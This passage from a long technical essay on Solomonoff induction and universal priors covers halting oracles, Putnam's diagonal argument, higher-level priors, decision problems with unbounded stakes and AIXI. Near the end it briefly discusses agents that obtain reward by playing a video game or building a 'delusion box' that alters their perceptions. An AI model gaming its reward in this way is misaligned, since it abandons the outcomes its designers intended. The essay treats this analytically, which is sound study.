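M can also predict almost as well as the true law while giving that law no weight. If the data are all zeros with probability Ω and all ones otherwise, M's extra loss is at most the few bits needed to specify "all zeros" or "all ones".

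### Time limits in place of an oracle

M gives no weight to the hypothesis that the alien box is an oracle, but it gives some to programs that imitate an oracle by using a time limit. Such an imitation runs the program that the scientists ask about for T steps, then predicts "stops" if the program has stopped by then and "never stops" otherwise. Suppose the scientists ask about six programs. The first stops after 5 steps, the second after 12, the fourth after 300 and the sixth after 9,000, while the third and fifth never stop. The imitation with T = 10 first goes wrong on the second program. With T = 1,000 it gets the first five right and the sixth wrong, and with T = 10,000 it gets all six right. Each wrong prediction rules out an imitation, and M then predicts using those with larger limits.

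A very large T can have a short description. A program can specify 10 to the power of a googol in a few lines, and nobody could ever run a program for that many steps to see whether it stops. Nobody could therefore distinguish an imitation with this limit from an oracle by running programs.

If the questions continue, however, the shortest description of a sufficient T grows without limit. No computable function of n bounds the running time of the slowest halting program among the first n, because such a function would solve the halting problem. The statement "the box is an oracle" stays the same length. Many people therefore feel that a reasonable person would eventually find the oracle simpler than another time limit.

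How soon that would happen depends on the questions. Suppose a different prior gave the oracle hypothesis 2⁶⁰ times less weight than the simplest imitation. If the scientists work through a fixed list of programs, the imitations that match all the answers need about 60 extra bits only after some 2⁴⁹ questions, which would take more than 60 billion years at one question an hour.

Harder questions would reduce the time to a few days. A program can approximate Ω from below and stop if the total passes 1/2. Asking whether it stops reveals the first binary digit of Ω. The next question uses 1/4 or 3/4 in place of 1/2, depending on the first answer, and reveals the second digit. If the scientists continue this way, each answer adds about one bit to M's loss. Storing a single count no longer works, because each question depends on the earlier answers. Sixty bits would take roughly 60 questions,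 or two and a half days.

On a fixed list, M eventually assigns a high probability to long runs of correct answers. Its total loss over the first trillion answers is about 50 bits plus the overhead. Even if the overhead were 1,000 bits, the average loss for a block of a million answers would be about a thousandth of a bit, which corresponds to a probability of about 99.9 per cent that the whole block is correct. At every stage, M still assigns probability zero to the box being right about every program on the infinite list.

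The AI in Dai's story is therefore wrong to conclude from its prior, M, that the box's record is due to chance. It is right that the oracle hypothesis has probability zero under M, but an AI that predicted with M would expect the box to keep answering correctly for a very long time.

### Predicting other things from the box

An oracle would be useful mainly for predicting other events. A program can search the whole numbers for a counterexample to a conjecture and stop if it finds one. If the oracle's answer is that this program never stops, no mathematician will ever find a counterexample. A short program can treat the oracle's answers as unpredictable and still predict that later observations will agree with them, because it reads the answers from the data instead of calculating them. Similarly, if two devices print the digits of Ω and one runs slightly behind the other, a program can predict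 the later device's output by copying the earlier one's.

The regret bound applies to these programs, but only to their total loss on all the data, so it does not show how well M predicts the predictable part alone. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, illustrate this with a program that sorts film files into black-and-white and colour. The sorting rule is simple, but any realistic probability law for the films is likely to be very complex, so a bound that covers both may be too large to be useful.

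*Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011) showed that M can detect any computable pattern within an otherwise unstructured sequence if we rescale its predictions. For example, every second bit might repeat the one before it. Without rescaling, M can fail even on very simple patterns.

Bauwens and Kuznetsov calculated how quickly the errors on the patterned bits shrink, where the error is the probability that M assigns to the wrong bit. The squares of the errors have a finite sum, but for some patterns the errors can add up to more than any fixed number. On some strings of length n, their sum is at least on the order of log n divided by (log log n)². By contrast, when a program computes the entire sequence, M's errors add up to at most about 0.7 times the program's length in bits, plus a constant.

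The finite limit on the squares is also very large. For a pattern whose program is k bits long, it grows slightly faster than 4ᵏ, so a 100-bit pattern has a limit with more than 60 digits. Bauwens and Kuznetsov do not know whether a much smaller limit holds in general, but they proved one for rules that label each item separately and run within a fixed computable time limit, as a simple film classifier would. For these rules, the limit grows as a power of k, apart from logarithmic factors. M can use the box's answers to predict other events, but the guarantees for that part of the data are much weaker than one might expect from the regret bound.

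### Objections to the defence

Even if M predicts well, it gives zero probability to the general claim that the box is an oracle. In *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* (2010), Dai argues that an agent with a universal prior of this kind could not realise that the prior is wrong. Abram Demski, who took part in the 2009 discussion, wanted a prior that could explicitly recognise a halting oracle if the evidence was strong enough. If we only want prediction, M does not need general claims, because it can still give a high probability to any finite set of observations that such a claim implies. But the physicists in the other thought experiment want to know what their constant is, and a theory of induction that can only predict its next million digits does not answer that question.

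The regret bound also compares M only with computable methods, so if none of them predicts the data well, M may predict badly too and still satisfy the bound. Sterkenburg compares this kind of defence to Hans Reichenbach's argument that, although we cannot prove that induction will succeed, it will succeed if any method does. He then points out that M is uncomputable, so people could not use it. They could approximate M, but any computable procedure for deciding when to stop and issue a prediction loses the guarantee, and nobody can follow an uncomputable one.

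The guarantee is weak against predictors with long programs. If it took a trillion bits to describe how a scientist reasons, the bound would allow the scientist to beat M by a trillion bits. M will often do much better, because shorter programs may predict almost as well as the scientist, but the bound does not guarantee this. Demski added that M is not the only prior that beats all computable methods, since some other uncomputable priors dominate M itself. The bound also applies only to log loss, and Dai constructed bets on which, he argued, M does far worse than a simple computable strategy.

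The defence also assumes that people reason computably. Dai asked in 2009 what would happen if a person could use uncomputable physics to think uncomputable thoughts. If the person consults an oracle whose answers also appear in M's data, the bound still applies, because the person's rule for using the answers is computable. The bound fails if the person consults the oracle in private. Someone with a private halting oracle could compute successive digits of Ω and predict them better than M by about a bit per digit, without limit. On a fixed list of halting questions, the same person would gain only about 30 bits, plus the overhead, over the first million answers.

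The assumption that people reason computably is also hard to separate from the assumption that nature is computable. Brains are physical objects, and much of the reason to think a program could reproduce what they do is that programs seem able to reproduce physical processes in general. A real halting oracle would be a physical process that no program could reproduce, so discovering one would make it less certain that a program could reproduce human reasoning.

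## Why a larger prior still leaves some hypotheses at zero

Enlarging the mixture can remove some of the zeros. If it also contained programs that can consult a halting oracle, the halting sequence would have positive prior probability, and so would the claim that the aliens' box is genuine. Every prior still gives zero to almost all infinite sequences. This would matter less if nobody could describe any of the neglected sequences, but for a wide range of priors, diagonal arguments show that some can be described. A diagonal argument converts a description of the prior into a description of a sequence that the prior leaves out.

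### Putnam's diagonal argument

Hilary Putnam published his argument in 1963 as a criticism of Rudolf Carnap, who wanted a formal rule for how strongly any evidence supports any hypothesis. Putnam set two conditions for such a rule. If the data follow a computable pattern, the rule's probability for the correct next bit should eventually rise above 1/2 and stay there, and a program should be able to calculate the rule's probabilities.

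No rule meets both conditions. Take any program that reads the bits so far and outputs a probability for the next one, and assume for simplicity that it outputs exact fractions. We can build a sequence against it by running it at each step and writing 0 if it gives 1 a probability above 1/2, and 1 otherwise. With invented probabilities, the first four steps might look like this:

| Bits so far | Predicted probability of 1 | Bit written | Probability the predictor gave that bit | Log loss |
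|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 1.74 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 1.32 |
| 101 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 | 2.32 |

Each bit of the sequence is one to which the predictor gives a probability of at most 1/2. The first four bits are 1010, which the predictor gives a probability of 0.012, less than the 1/16 that a fair coin gives them. If the predictor now picks up the alternation and gives 1 a probability of 0.9, the next bit is 0. The predictor therefore loses at least 1 bit at every step, or at least a million bits after a million steps. Yet the sequence is computable, and the program that builds it predicts every bit without loss. That program consists of the predictor plus a few instructions, so every computable predictor fails on some pattern that is hardly more complex than the predictor itself.

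Carnap was willing to narrow the first condition to laws under which each outcome depends on a fixed number of preceding ones, as Sterkenburg recounts in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*. This excludes Putnam's example of a law that puts red at exactly the prime-numbered positions, which Carnap said no physicist would take seriously. Putnam thought that existing scientific methods could establish such a law, and that an adequate rule therefore had to be able to as well.

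Putnam also believed that scientists escape the argument because they invent theories as they go. They can use the first theory proposed that fits all the data so far, and if anyone ever proposes the true pattern, they will eventually settle on it for good. Sterkenburg answers that Putnam is comparing a general scheme with a specific rule. Once a program determines which theories are proposed and in what order, the scheme becomes a computable predictor, and the construction defeats it too. If Putnam leaves the proposals open, a Bayesian can leave the prior open too.

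### How M avoids the argument, and where it returns

Solomonoff and Levin avoided the argument by requiring less of the program that calculates the prior. A simpler case shows how this works. No program can list exactly the programs that print forever, because flipping the digits along the diagonal would then give a program that prints forever but isn't on the list. A program can list them all if the list may also include programs that get stuck. The program that flips the digits can be on this list without contradiction, because it may get stuck before printing the digit at its own place.

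The wider class of priors consists of the semimeasures that programs can approximate from below, and M is a universal member of it. To build Putnam's sequence against M, a program would have to find, at each step, a next bit with a probability of at most 1/2. Approximation from below can show that a probability is above some value, but not that it is at or below that value. If the probabilities M gives to the two possible next bits summed to 1, a lower bound on one would give an upper bound on the other, but they sum to less than 1.

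This protects M(x), but a prediction is the ratio M(x1)/M(x), and an approximation to a ratio can rise or fall. Suppose the programs found so far contribute 0.03 to M(x1) and 0.04 to M(x), so the ratio is 0.75. If the computation then finds programs that print x followed by 0, and these add 0.02 to M(x), the ratio falls to 0.5.

*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that no other method can approximate M's predictions from below either. Sterkenburg gives a more direct proof. Suppose that a program could do it. Another program could then use the approximation to print ones until it shows that M gives another 1 a probability above 1/2, print a 0, and repeat. Each run of ones must end, because a sequence that continued with ones forever would be computable, and M's predictions approach the truth on every computable sequence. The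 resulting sequence is also computable, so M's predictions should approach certainty on it. But M gives each of its infinitely many zeros a probability below 1/2, which is a contradiction. Approximation from below would be enough for this construction because it only needs to confirm that a probability is above 1/2.

M's predictions are still limit-computable, which means that a program can output a series of guesses that converges to the correct value. The guesses may move away from that value for a while, and no program can determine in general when they are close enough. Leike and Hutter compare this to an algorithm that we can stop at any time for a provisional answer. Anything harder than limit-computable requires some kind of halting oracle. Rescaling M's predictions so that they add up to 1 keeps them limit-computable, but discarding the programs that do not print forever may not.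 Leike and Hutter construct a universal machine for which the resulting prior is not limit-computable.

### Adding a halting oracle

A program with a halting oracle can calculate M's predictions as accurately as we like. It can check whether M(x) exceeds a given number by using the oracle to determine whether a search that adds up the weights of the programs for x will ever pass that number. It can therefore build Putnam's sequence against M, allowing for rounding. The sequence is uncomputable, and the probability M assigns to its first n bits shrinks towards zero as n grows.

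Let M′ be the prior we get by giving the universal machine a halting oracle. M′ assigns positive probability to Putnam's sequence against M, to the halting sequence and to the digits of Ω. It also assigns weight to a coin whose bias only an oracle program can calculate.

M′ still gives some sequences a limiting probability of zero. The proof that no program solves the halting problem also works for programs with an oracle, so none of them can compute the sequence that records which oracle programs halt. The proof that M gives every uncomputable sequence a limiting probability of zero also works when every program has the oracle, so M′ gives this second halting sequence a limiting probability of zero. Sterkenburg notes that the diagonal arguments against a universal predictor carry over to higher levels in the same way. Dai had made the general point in 2005 that a prior based on any type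 of computer gives probability zero to a machine that solves the halting problem for that type.

None of this shows that oracles are impossible. Ord and Kieu point out in *The Diagonal Method and Hypercomputation* that the contradiction arises only if a type of machine can compute its own diagonal function. A halting oracle for ordinary programs is not an ordinary program, so its existence would be logically consistent.

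We could also combine all the levels, with a weight of 1/2 for M, 1/4 for M′, 1/8 for the prior based on the next oracle, and so on. This mixture gives a positive probability to every sequence that the language of arithmetic can define, but not to the sequence that records which statements of arithmetic are true. Alfred Tarski proved that the language of arithmetic cannot define which of its own statements are true. If it could, it would contain a statement that amounts to "this statement is not true", which is a contradiction because the statement would be true exactly when it was not true.

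### Descriptions that a program may revise

The halting sequence can also get a positive probability without an oracle. Schmidhuber, in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, allows a program to change digits that it has already printed. The program describes an infinite sequence if every digit eventually settles on its value in that sequence. A short program can describe the halting sequence this way if it starts every digit at 0, runs all programs in parallel, and changes the nth digit to 1 if the nth program halts. Each digit changes at most once, but an observer can't always tell whether a 0 is final.

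Revisable programs describe exactly the sequences that a program with a halting oracle can print. With the oracle, a program can determine whether a digit will ever change again. Conversely, a revisable program can use "never stops" as the oracle's answer to every query, then correct its output whenever a queried program stops.

A prior over all revisable descriptions still assigns zero probability to the sequence that records which revisable programs settle. Schmidhuber proves that no program can determine in every case whether a revisable program settles, even if its answers may be wrong for a finite time first. In the 2009 discussion with Dai, Abram Demski noted that this kind of prior is not limit-computable, but suggested approximating part of it by using a theorem prover to find as many programs as possible that settle.

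Schmidhuber also studied restricted machines that may revise their output only if the new output comes later in alphabetical order. Changing a 0 to a 1 satisfies this rule, so the halting sequence still has a description. Their universal prior dominates M. It is also limit-computable, because the probability of any string is the difference between two numbers that a program can approximate from below. A limit-computable prior can therefore give the halting sequence a positive probability.

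However, no limit-computable prior dominates all the others, a result that Schmidhuber credits to Hutter. This follows from Putnam's construction, in which a program with a halting oracle can calculate any given limit-computable prior and build a sequence that the prior predicts badly. A program that can revise its output can describe that sequence, so another limit-computable prior can give it probability 1, while the probability that the original prior gives to the sequence's first n bits shrinks towards zero as n grows.

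### Definitions in set theory

Dai proposed skipping all these levels and using definitions in the language of set theory, which can express almost all of mathematics. A definition of length l, written in an alphabet of n symbols, adds n⁻ˡ to the probability of the object it defines. As with programs, no definition may be the beginning of another, or the total probability could exceed 1. The truths of arithmetic have a positive probability under this prior because set theory can define them.

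Dai later realised that this prior gives zero to a device that decides every statement of set theory, because by Tarski's theorem set theory cannot define the list of its own truths. When he presented a version of the problem in *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*, one commenter argued that zero might be the right probability. If the device could answer any question about the universe, someone could ask it whether it would answer "no" to that very question. Dai replied that his device evaluates only statements of a formal logic, not statements about the universe that contains it. That seems to answer the objection, because the device does not have to handle the paradoxical question.

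Another commenter asked what the prior does with the definition "0 if the continuum hypothesis is true, otherwise 1". The continuum hypothesis says that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers and smaller than the set of real numbers, and the standard axioms neither prove nor refute it. Dai answered that the definition adds to the probability of 0 if the hypothesis is true and of 1 if it is false. This answer assumes that the hypothesis has a definite truth value, and even then nobody knows how to find out which probability should be higher. With M, by contrast, running the computation for longer eventually leads to the right value.

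| What the prior covers | Something it adds | Something still at zero |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary programs | all computable sequences | the halting sequence |
| Programs with a halting oracle | the halting sequence | which oracle programs stop |
| Revisable programs | the halting sequence, without an oracle | which revisable programs settle |
| All levels of oracle combined | every sequence definable in arithmetic | the truths of arithmetic |
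| Definitions in set theory | the truths of arithmetic | the truths of set theory |

The same conflict appears when probabilities apply to sentences instead of data. In *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) say Putnam wanted a language rich enough for science and probabilities that people can access. They examine a framework by Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir in which every truth of arithmetic has probability 1. These probabilities cannot be defined in arithmetic, because "has probability 1" would then define arithmetical truth, which Tarski proved impossible. Mercier and colleagues then weaken the framework by basing it on what is provable. Probabilities of this weaker kind can be defined in arithmetic, but no program can compute them.

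### Dai's argument from Berry's paradox

Berry's paradox concerns the phrase "the smallest whole number that no phrase of fewer than twenty words can define". The phrase has fourteen words, so it seems to define a number that no phrase that short can define. Dai used the same idea in 2009 to argue that no prior can be universal.

His argument uses the number 3↑↑↑3, written in Donald Knuth's arrow notation. The number 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power of 3³, or about 7.6 trillion, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents containing that many threes. The probabilities in any prior P over the whole numbers add up to at most 1, so some numbers must have a probability below 1/3↑↑↑3. Let x be the smallest of these. The phrase "the smallest number with a probability below 1/3↑↑↑3 under P" is a short description of x, not counting the definition of P. If a universal prior must give a reasonable probability to anything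 with a short description, P is not universal.

For example, suppose P gives each number n, starting from 1, a probability of 1/(n(n+1)). With a threshold of one in a thousand, x is 32, because 31 has probability 1/992 and 32 has probability 1/1056. With a threshold of 1/(3↑↑↑3), x is unimaginably large, but its description is hardly any longer.

If P is computable, as in this example, a short program can find x by checking each number in turn. M then gives x a far higher probability than P does, so P falls short even by Solomonoff's standard. If P is based on M, no program can carry out the search, because approximation from below never shows that a probability is under the threshold. A commenter on *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* objected on these grounds that Solomonoff induction would not count the phrase as a description of x. Dai answered that uncomputable physics might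 let someone build a device that finds x and shows it to us, and he asked how we could be so sure that it does not. The argument against M therefore depends on whether descriptions that no program can use should count.

Demski asked whether the argument required that description length alone determine probability. Dai responded with a version based on dominance. For each n, let xₙ be the first object to which P gives a probability below 1/3↑↑↑n. A second prior, P′, gives xₙ a probability of 1/3ⁿ and scales down all other probabilities by a common factor so that the total is 1. At n = 2, P gives x₂ a probability below one in 7.6 trillion, while P′ gives it 1/9, which is more than 800 billion times as high. This ratio grows without limit as n increases, so P does not dominate P′.

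Demski first replied that "the first object with a probability below 1/3↑↑↑3" may be ill-defined. Tarski avoided paradoxes about truth by arranging languages in a hierarchy, in which each language can define truth for those below it but not for itself. Demski thought the phrase referred to all the levels at once and so belonged to none of them. Dai pointed out that for any particular well-defined P, the object is also well-defined, at most one level above P. The difficulty arises only if we speak of all well-defined priors together. Demski agreed that this still left an easy way to defeat any particular candidate for a universal prior. He expected any solution to the standard paradoxes to carry over to this one, or thought someone might explain why the situation is acceptable.

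### Where to stop

One response is to stop at ordinary programs because people can only carry out computable methods. Demski partly accepted this, reasoning that an improved prior could not strictly dominate M in practice because programs would have to approximate it. On this view, his request for a prior that could recognise a halting oracle was a request for a universal prior with an extra feature.

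This response is weak because M is not a computable method either. If limit-computable methods count too, M is not universal among them, since Schmidhuber's limit-computable prior dominates it. Sterkenburg replies to the possible claim that M strikes the best balance between Putnam's two conditions by saying that one could just as well call it unsatisfactory on both.

It may be more reasonable to stop wherever the best current physics does. One commenter on Dai's post argued that if someone built a device that produced uncomputable results, we should redefine "computable" to include them. Scientists would probably do something like this, but they could not do it with Bayes's rule, because M gives the device probability zero. They would have to use their own judgement to replace the prior, and the theory doesn't specify when the evidence is strong enough to justify this.

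They could avoid this by giving the next level a small weight in advance. If a prior gave M′ a weight of 2⁻²⁰ and M the rest, its total log loss on any data would be at most 0.0000014 bits higher than M's. But no ordinary program can approximate this prior, even in the limit, so people without an oracle could not use it as they might use M. The prior would also assign zero probability to anything that requires a stronger oracle. Schmidhuber limits himself to universes whose history has a revisable description. He says there is no physical evidence against this assumption but calls it a major inductive bias.

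The remaining response is to accept that no prior is universal. Sterkenburg draws this conclusion and recommends asking which assumptions suit a given problem. The diagonal arguments support this response best, although they do not show that some hypothesis must have probability zero under every prior. Each argument starts from a particular prior and shows that it leaves something out, which a different prior can include. Someone who takes a particular oracle seriously can therefore give it a positive probability, but the new prior will be harder to approximate and will still leave out stronger oracles.

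## Why good prediction does not guarantee good decisions

No prior covers every hypothesis, but M's total log loss exceeds that of any computable predictor by at most a fixed number of bits. In *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*, Dai asked whether this is good enough in practice, so that an AI that approximated Solomonoff induction would do as well as any other agent we might build, even if its beliefs were wrong. The bound does not settle the question, because log loss depends only on the probability a predictor gave to the data that arrived. The value of a choice can also depend on the size of the stakes, on parts of the world that the data do not show, and on what would have happened if the agent had acted differently.

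### A game that M always loses

In 2009 Dai described a game in which players guess the next bit of a sequence and score a point for each correct guess. One player always guesses the bit to which M assigns the higher probability, and the other always guesses 0. The sequence applies Putnam's construction to M. Someone with a hypothetical computer powerful enough to work out M's prediction writes the opposite bit in every round.

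The player who follows M is wrong every time, so the player who always guesses 0 is right whenever M favours 1. This happens infinitely often, because the next bit is 1 whenever M favours 0, and a long enough run of ones makes M favour 1. The lead of "always guess 0" therefore grows without limit. In each round either "always guess 0" or "always guess 1" is right, so over a million rounds at least one of them scores 500,000 points or more, while the player who follows M scores none.

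Yudkowsky replied that M's guarantee covers log loss, not the number of correct guesses. He compared the game to choosing between two doors, one hiding a lady and the other a tiger, where the environment always puts the tiger behind the door that a particular decision procedure will pick. Almost any other procedure does better in that environment. He expected M's probabilities in Dai's game to approach 1/2, so that M would lose by only a finite amount to a predictor that treated the sequence as coin tosses.

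He did not prove this, but the regret bound implies it. M gives each bit that appears a probability of at most 1/2, so it loses at least 1 bit per round, while the coin predictor loses exactly 1. M's extra loss is therefore never negative, and its total over all rounds cannot exceed −log₂ w, where w is the weight of the fair coin. So the extra loss per round must shrink towards zero, and M's probabilities must approach 1/2. For example, if the total cannot exceed 100 bits, M can give the bit that appears a probability below 0.4 in at most 310 rounds, because each such round adds at least 0.32 bits to the total.

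Yudkowsky is therefore right about log loss, and Dai is right about the number of errors. When M gives the two bits probabilities of 0.4999 and 0.5001, its log loss is almost the same as a fair coin's, but a player who has to name one bit, and names the likelier one, is completely wrong if the other comes up. A player who guessed each bit at random, with the probability M gives it, would do much better. With the same limit of 100 bits, this player's expected score would never fall more than about 35 points short of half the rounds, however long the game lasted, provided that the sequence's author could not foresee the random choices.

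Dai quoted a bound by Hutter on the number of errors M makes, but it applies only when the data come from a computable source. One commenter on *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* thought the best response to a sequence without a computable source was to treat it as random, since for any formally defined predictor, someone could construct a sequence that defeats it.

### A game without an adversary

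Yudkowsky thought that accurate probabilities should generally lead to good decisions unless the environment is a superior intelligence working against the agent. He asked for a more natural counterexample, and Dai offered one based on the busy beaver function, BB(n). This function gives the largest number that any program of size n or less can print before stopping, and it eventually outgrows every function that a program can compute.

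The sequence in this game is BB(1) ones, then a zero, then BB(2) ones, a zero, BB(4) ones, a zero and so on, with the program size doubling each time. In each round the player can take either a safe payment of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ units or a bet that pays 1 unit if the next bit is 0 and nothing otherwise. Someone who knows how the sequence works will take the safe payment in every round after the first few blocks, because the safe payments over a single block soon add up to far more than 1 unit.

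A player who follows M bets on 0 whenever M gives 0 a probability above 2⁻¹⁰⁰. This happens in rounds that a short program can pick out using the earlier blocks, such as the round when the current run of ones reaches twice the length of the previous run, or the square of that length. Dai argued that all these bets lose once the blocks are long enough, because no program that short can then pick out the round in which the block ends. The player gives up a safe payment with each losing bet, and there are infinitely many blocks, so the total loss grows without limit.

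The regret bound still holds in this game. A computable predictor that assigned a much lower probability to a zero in these rounds would have only slightly lower log loss when a one occurred. Its log loss on an unexpected zero could be enormous, whereas correctly predicting a zero never earns more than 1 unit in the game.

The losing bets become extremely rare as the blocks grow, so Dai also proposed a sequence whose blocks grow more slowly. Each new block's length is the smallest number that takes more than 100 bits to describe, given the earlier lengths. Every smaller number has a description of 100 bits or fewer, so the player who follows M keeps betting on 0 through most of the block and stops just as the zero arrives. The losses are now frequent, but the block lengths are chosen because short programs can't produce them, which comes close to designing the sequence to defeat M. In both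 versions the player loses at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰ units per round on average, so it would take an extremely long game to lose a noticeable amount.

### When the stakes have no limit

Much larger losses are possible when the stakes are unlimited. A difference of 10 bits in log loss corresponds to a factor of 1,024 in probability, and the whole difference can come from a single event. Suppose a rival predictor assigns some event a probability of 1/1,024 and M assigns it 1/1,048,576. M's loss is 10 bits greater than the rival's if the event happens and very slightly smaller if it does not. Under the rival's probabilities, M's expected extra loss is less than 0.01 bits.

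Now suppose that a ticket costs 1 unit and pays a prize if the event happens.

| Prize | Ticket's net value using the rival's probability | Ticket's net value using M's probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −0.90 | −1.00 |
| 100,000 | 96.7 | −0.90 |
| 10,000,000 | 9,765 | 8.5 |

For every prize between 1,024 and 1,048,576 units, the two disagree about whether to buy the ticket. If no prize could exceed 1,000 units, they would always agree. When prizes have no upper limit, even a small difference in probability reverses some choices.

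When the stakes have a limit, a small gap in log loss guarantees that expected utilities are close. Pinsker's inequality implies that if the expected gap is D bits, the two predictors' expected utilities for any option differ by at most about 0.59√D times the range of possible utilities. In this example, that is about 5 per cent of the range. If the range is infinite, the inequality gives no limit.

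Dai proposed a bet in which nobody needs to know the numerical value of the probability or the reward. A person believes that the next bit is 0 with probability 1/BB(100), and the reward for correctly guessing 0 is BB(101) units. The expected reward is BB(101)/BB(100) units, which is more than 1 if BB(101) is larger than BB(100).

The busy beaver number BB(n) is the largest number of ones that a two-symbol Turing machine with n states can leave on an initially blank tape when it halts. BB(1) to BB(5) are 1, 4, 6, 13 and 4,098.

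| Probability | Prize | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1/BB(2) = 1/4 | BB(3) = 6 | 1.5 |
| 1/BB(3) = 1/6 | BB(4) = 13 | 2.2 |
| 1/BB(4) = 1/13 | BB(5) = 4,098 | 315 |

If each bet costs 1 unit, all three are worth taking. A person could know this without knowing any of the numbers, because an extra state always lets a machine print at least one more 1, so BB(n+1) is larger than BB(n). If each bet costs 2 units, the first is no longer worth taking, and knowing that the function increases is not enough to tell which of the others are.

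Dai did not prove that his prize was large enough to justify any particular cost. This is easier to prove if the two program sizes are further apart. A program can run the size-100 program with the largest output, BB(100), and multiply that output by a thousand. If the extra instructions add at most 100 to the program's size, BB(200) is at least a thousand times BB(100), so a prize of BB(200) with probability 1/BB(100) has an expected value of at least 1,000 units.

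M can represent the belief in a single such bet, because BB(100) is a particular number and some program contains it. If a person faces a series of these bets, with n equal to 100, 101, 102 and so on, no program can compute all the probabilities, even though the person can describe them in one sentence. Dominance then gives no fixed limit on how far M's probabilities may fall below the person's.

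Yudkowsky did not see what kind of decision problem would give such beliefs an advantage, since M already includes every consistent set of probabilities that a program can compute. Demski suggested calling the person's probabilities incompletely specified, because the person's logic can prove only some facts about them. He found it hard to see how such probabilities could guide action without a specific value for the utility. Dai answered that a person choosing between A and B only needs to prove that A has the higher expected utility. He later noted a similar idea in Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which starts with one strategy and searches for changes it can prove are improvements. For some pairs, neither option can be proved better, and Dai said these cases would require a theory of mathematical uncertainty, which he did not have.

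### Different worlds with the same data

Two hypotheses can predict the same data even when the best action depends on which one is true. Suppose an agent watches a video feed of a town. In one possible world the town is real, and in another a machine generates exactly the same pictures and nobody lives there. Sending aid uses resources worth 10 units and does 40 units of good if the town is real and none otherwise. An agent that gives the real town a probability of 7/8 expects a net benefit of 25 units from sending aid, while one that gives it 1/8 expects a net loss of 5. Both agents make the same predictions about every frame, so their log losses are equal. In M, the two worlds are programs with identical output, so M's predictions depend only on their combined weight.

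Now suppose that the real town depends on some uncomputable process that never affects the feed. No program reproduces that world, so it gets zero probability, and sending aid has an expected value of −10 units however many people live there. M still predicts the feed perfectly, but the zero probability determines the decision about aid.

An agent that cared only about its own perceptions would avoid the problem. In *Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI*, de Blanc (2009) assumed such an agent when he proved that unbounded utilities can leave expected utility without a finite value. He called this perhaps the most philosophically questionable assumption in the paper, because it is like assuming that a person cares about their perception of their family instead of their family.

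*A utility maximizing varient of AIXI* proposes assigning utility to the program that runs the world, together with the agent's actions. *Save the princess* credits a version of this idea to Alex Mennen and compares it with assigning utility to observations. It proves that each approach can produce every choice the other can. To turn utilities for worlds into a utility for a record of observations, we average over the worlds that could have produced the record, weighted by their probabilities. For the agent that gives the real town a probability of 7/8, the average value of sending aid is 25 units. A world with zero weight still has no effect, because the averaging uses the prior.

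Designers who specify utilities for observations might assign high values to a series of observations they associate with rescuing a princess, and the agent might find it easier to obtain them by playing a video game. The title *Save the princess* refers to this problem. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau studied a more general case called a delusion box, a device that changes what the agent perceives. *Save the princess* argues that an agent with a well-specified utility function would not choose to build one, but the proof assumes that the agent's designers can identify all the environments in which a delusion box is possible and assign suitable utilities to those environments.

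A commenter on *Save the princess* objected that assigning utility to worlds also fails if the real world is at least as computationally complex as the agent. M would still match any computable prediction of what the agent perceives, but it would not contain a simulation of the true world. The agent would have to apply its utility function to approximations, which might give the wrong utilities even if they predicted its perceptions well. The commenter agreed that the method might work if similar worlds always had similar utilities, but thought that this assumed away the hard part.

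One contributor to the discussion of *Anatomy of multiversal utility functions* thought that a computable agent need not consider uncomputable worlds, because it cannot directly evaluate them. The contributor also considered the reply that the agent could use proofs to reason about them. The bet that pays BB(200) supports this reply, because a person can prove that the bet is worth taking without calculating the prize. An agent's inability to simulate a world is therefore not enough reason for the agent to ignore it.

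### AIXI

In the examples so far, the agent's choices do not affect which data arrive. In practice an agent learns about the results of the actions it takes, and it may never learn about the alternatives. Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000 as an extension of Solomonoff induction to agents that act. At each step AIXI takes an action and receives an observation and a numerical reward. Its hypotheses are programs that respond to actions, possibly with the help of coin flips, and it combines them in a mixture like M:

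$$\xi(e\mid a)=\sum_\nu w_\nu\,\nu(e\mid a)$$

Here a is the sequence of actions, e is the sequence of observations and rewards, and ν is a possible environment with weight w_ν. AIXI follows the policy, or complete plan of action, with the highest expected total reward under this mixture. In the usual definition, each reward is between 0 and 1 and later rewards count for less, so the total is always finite.

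*Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that AIXI is uncomputable although all the environments it considers are computable, so the agent is more powerful than the world it reasons about. Leike (2017) shows that a machine could compute AIXI's choices if it had an oracle for the halting problem of machines that themselves have a halting oracle, though a weaker oracle may be enough. An agent whose expected reward comes within a fixed margin of AIXI's can be limit-computable.

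AIXI learns to predict the results of its own policy, but not necessarily those of other policies. Suppose it can open one of two doors each day. Door A always gives a reward of 0.3. Door B would give a reward of 1, but under AIXI's prior, opening it almost certainly leads to zero reward forever. AIXI keeps opening door A and predicts the results perfectly. It never receives evidence about door B, so its belief about that door doesn't change.

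### Priors that AIXI never corrects

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that a universal prior can trap AIXI in this way. They start with any universal mixture ξ and any computable policy π, however foolish. They then define an environment ν that behaves exactly as ξ predicts while the agent follows π, but gives zero reward forever after the agent's first departure from π. They call this permanent zero "hell". The new prior is

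$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

where ε is a small positive number. This is still a universal mixture, because every computable environment keeps a positive weight.

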